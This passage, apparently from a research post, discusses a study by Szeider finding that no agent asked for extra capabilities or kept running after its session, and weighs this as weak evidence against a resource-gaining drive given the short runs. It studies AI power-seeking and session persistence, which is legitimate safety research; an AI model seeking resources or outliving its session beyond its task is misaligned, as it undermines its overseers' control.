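Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is mild evidence against a general drive to gain resources, because the agents could have asked the operator for them, and Claude Sonnet sent about eight messages per run. But the agents had only ten cycles and no long-term aim that more resources would have served, so even an agent that gathers resources to make other goals easier would have had little reason to start.
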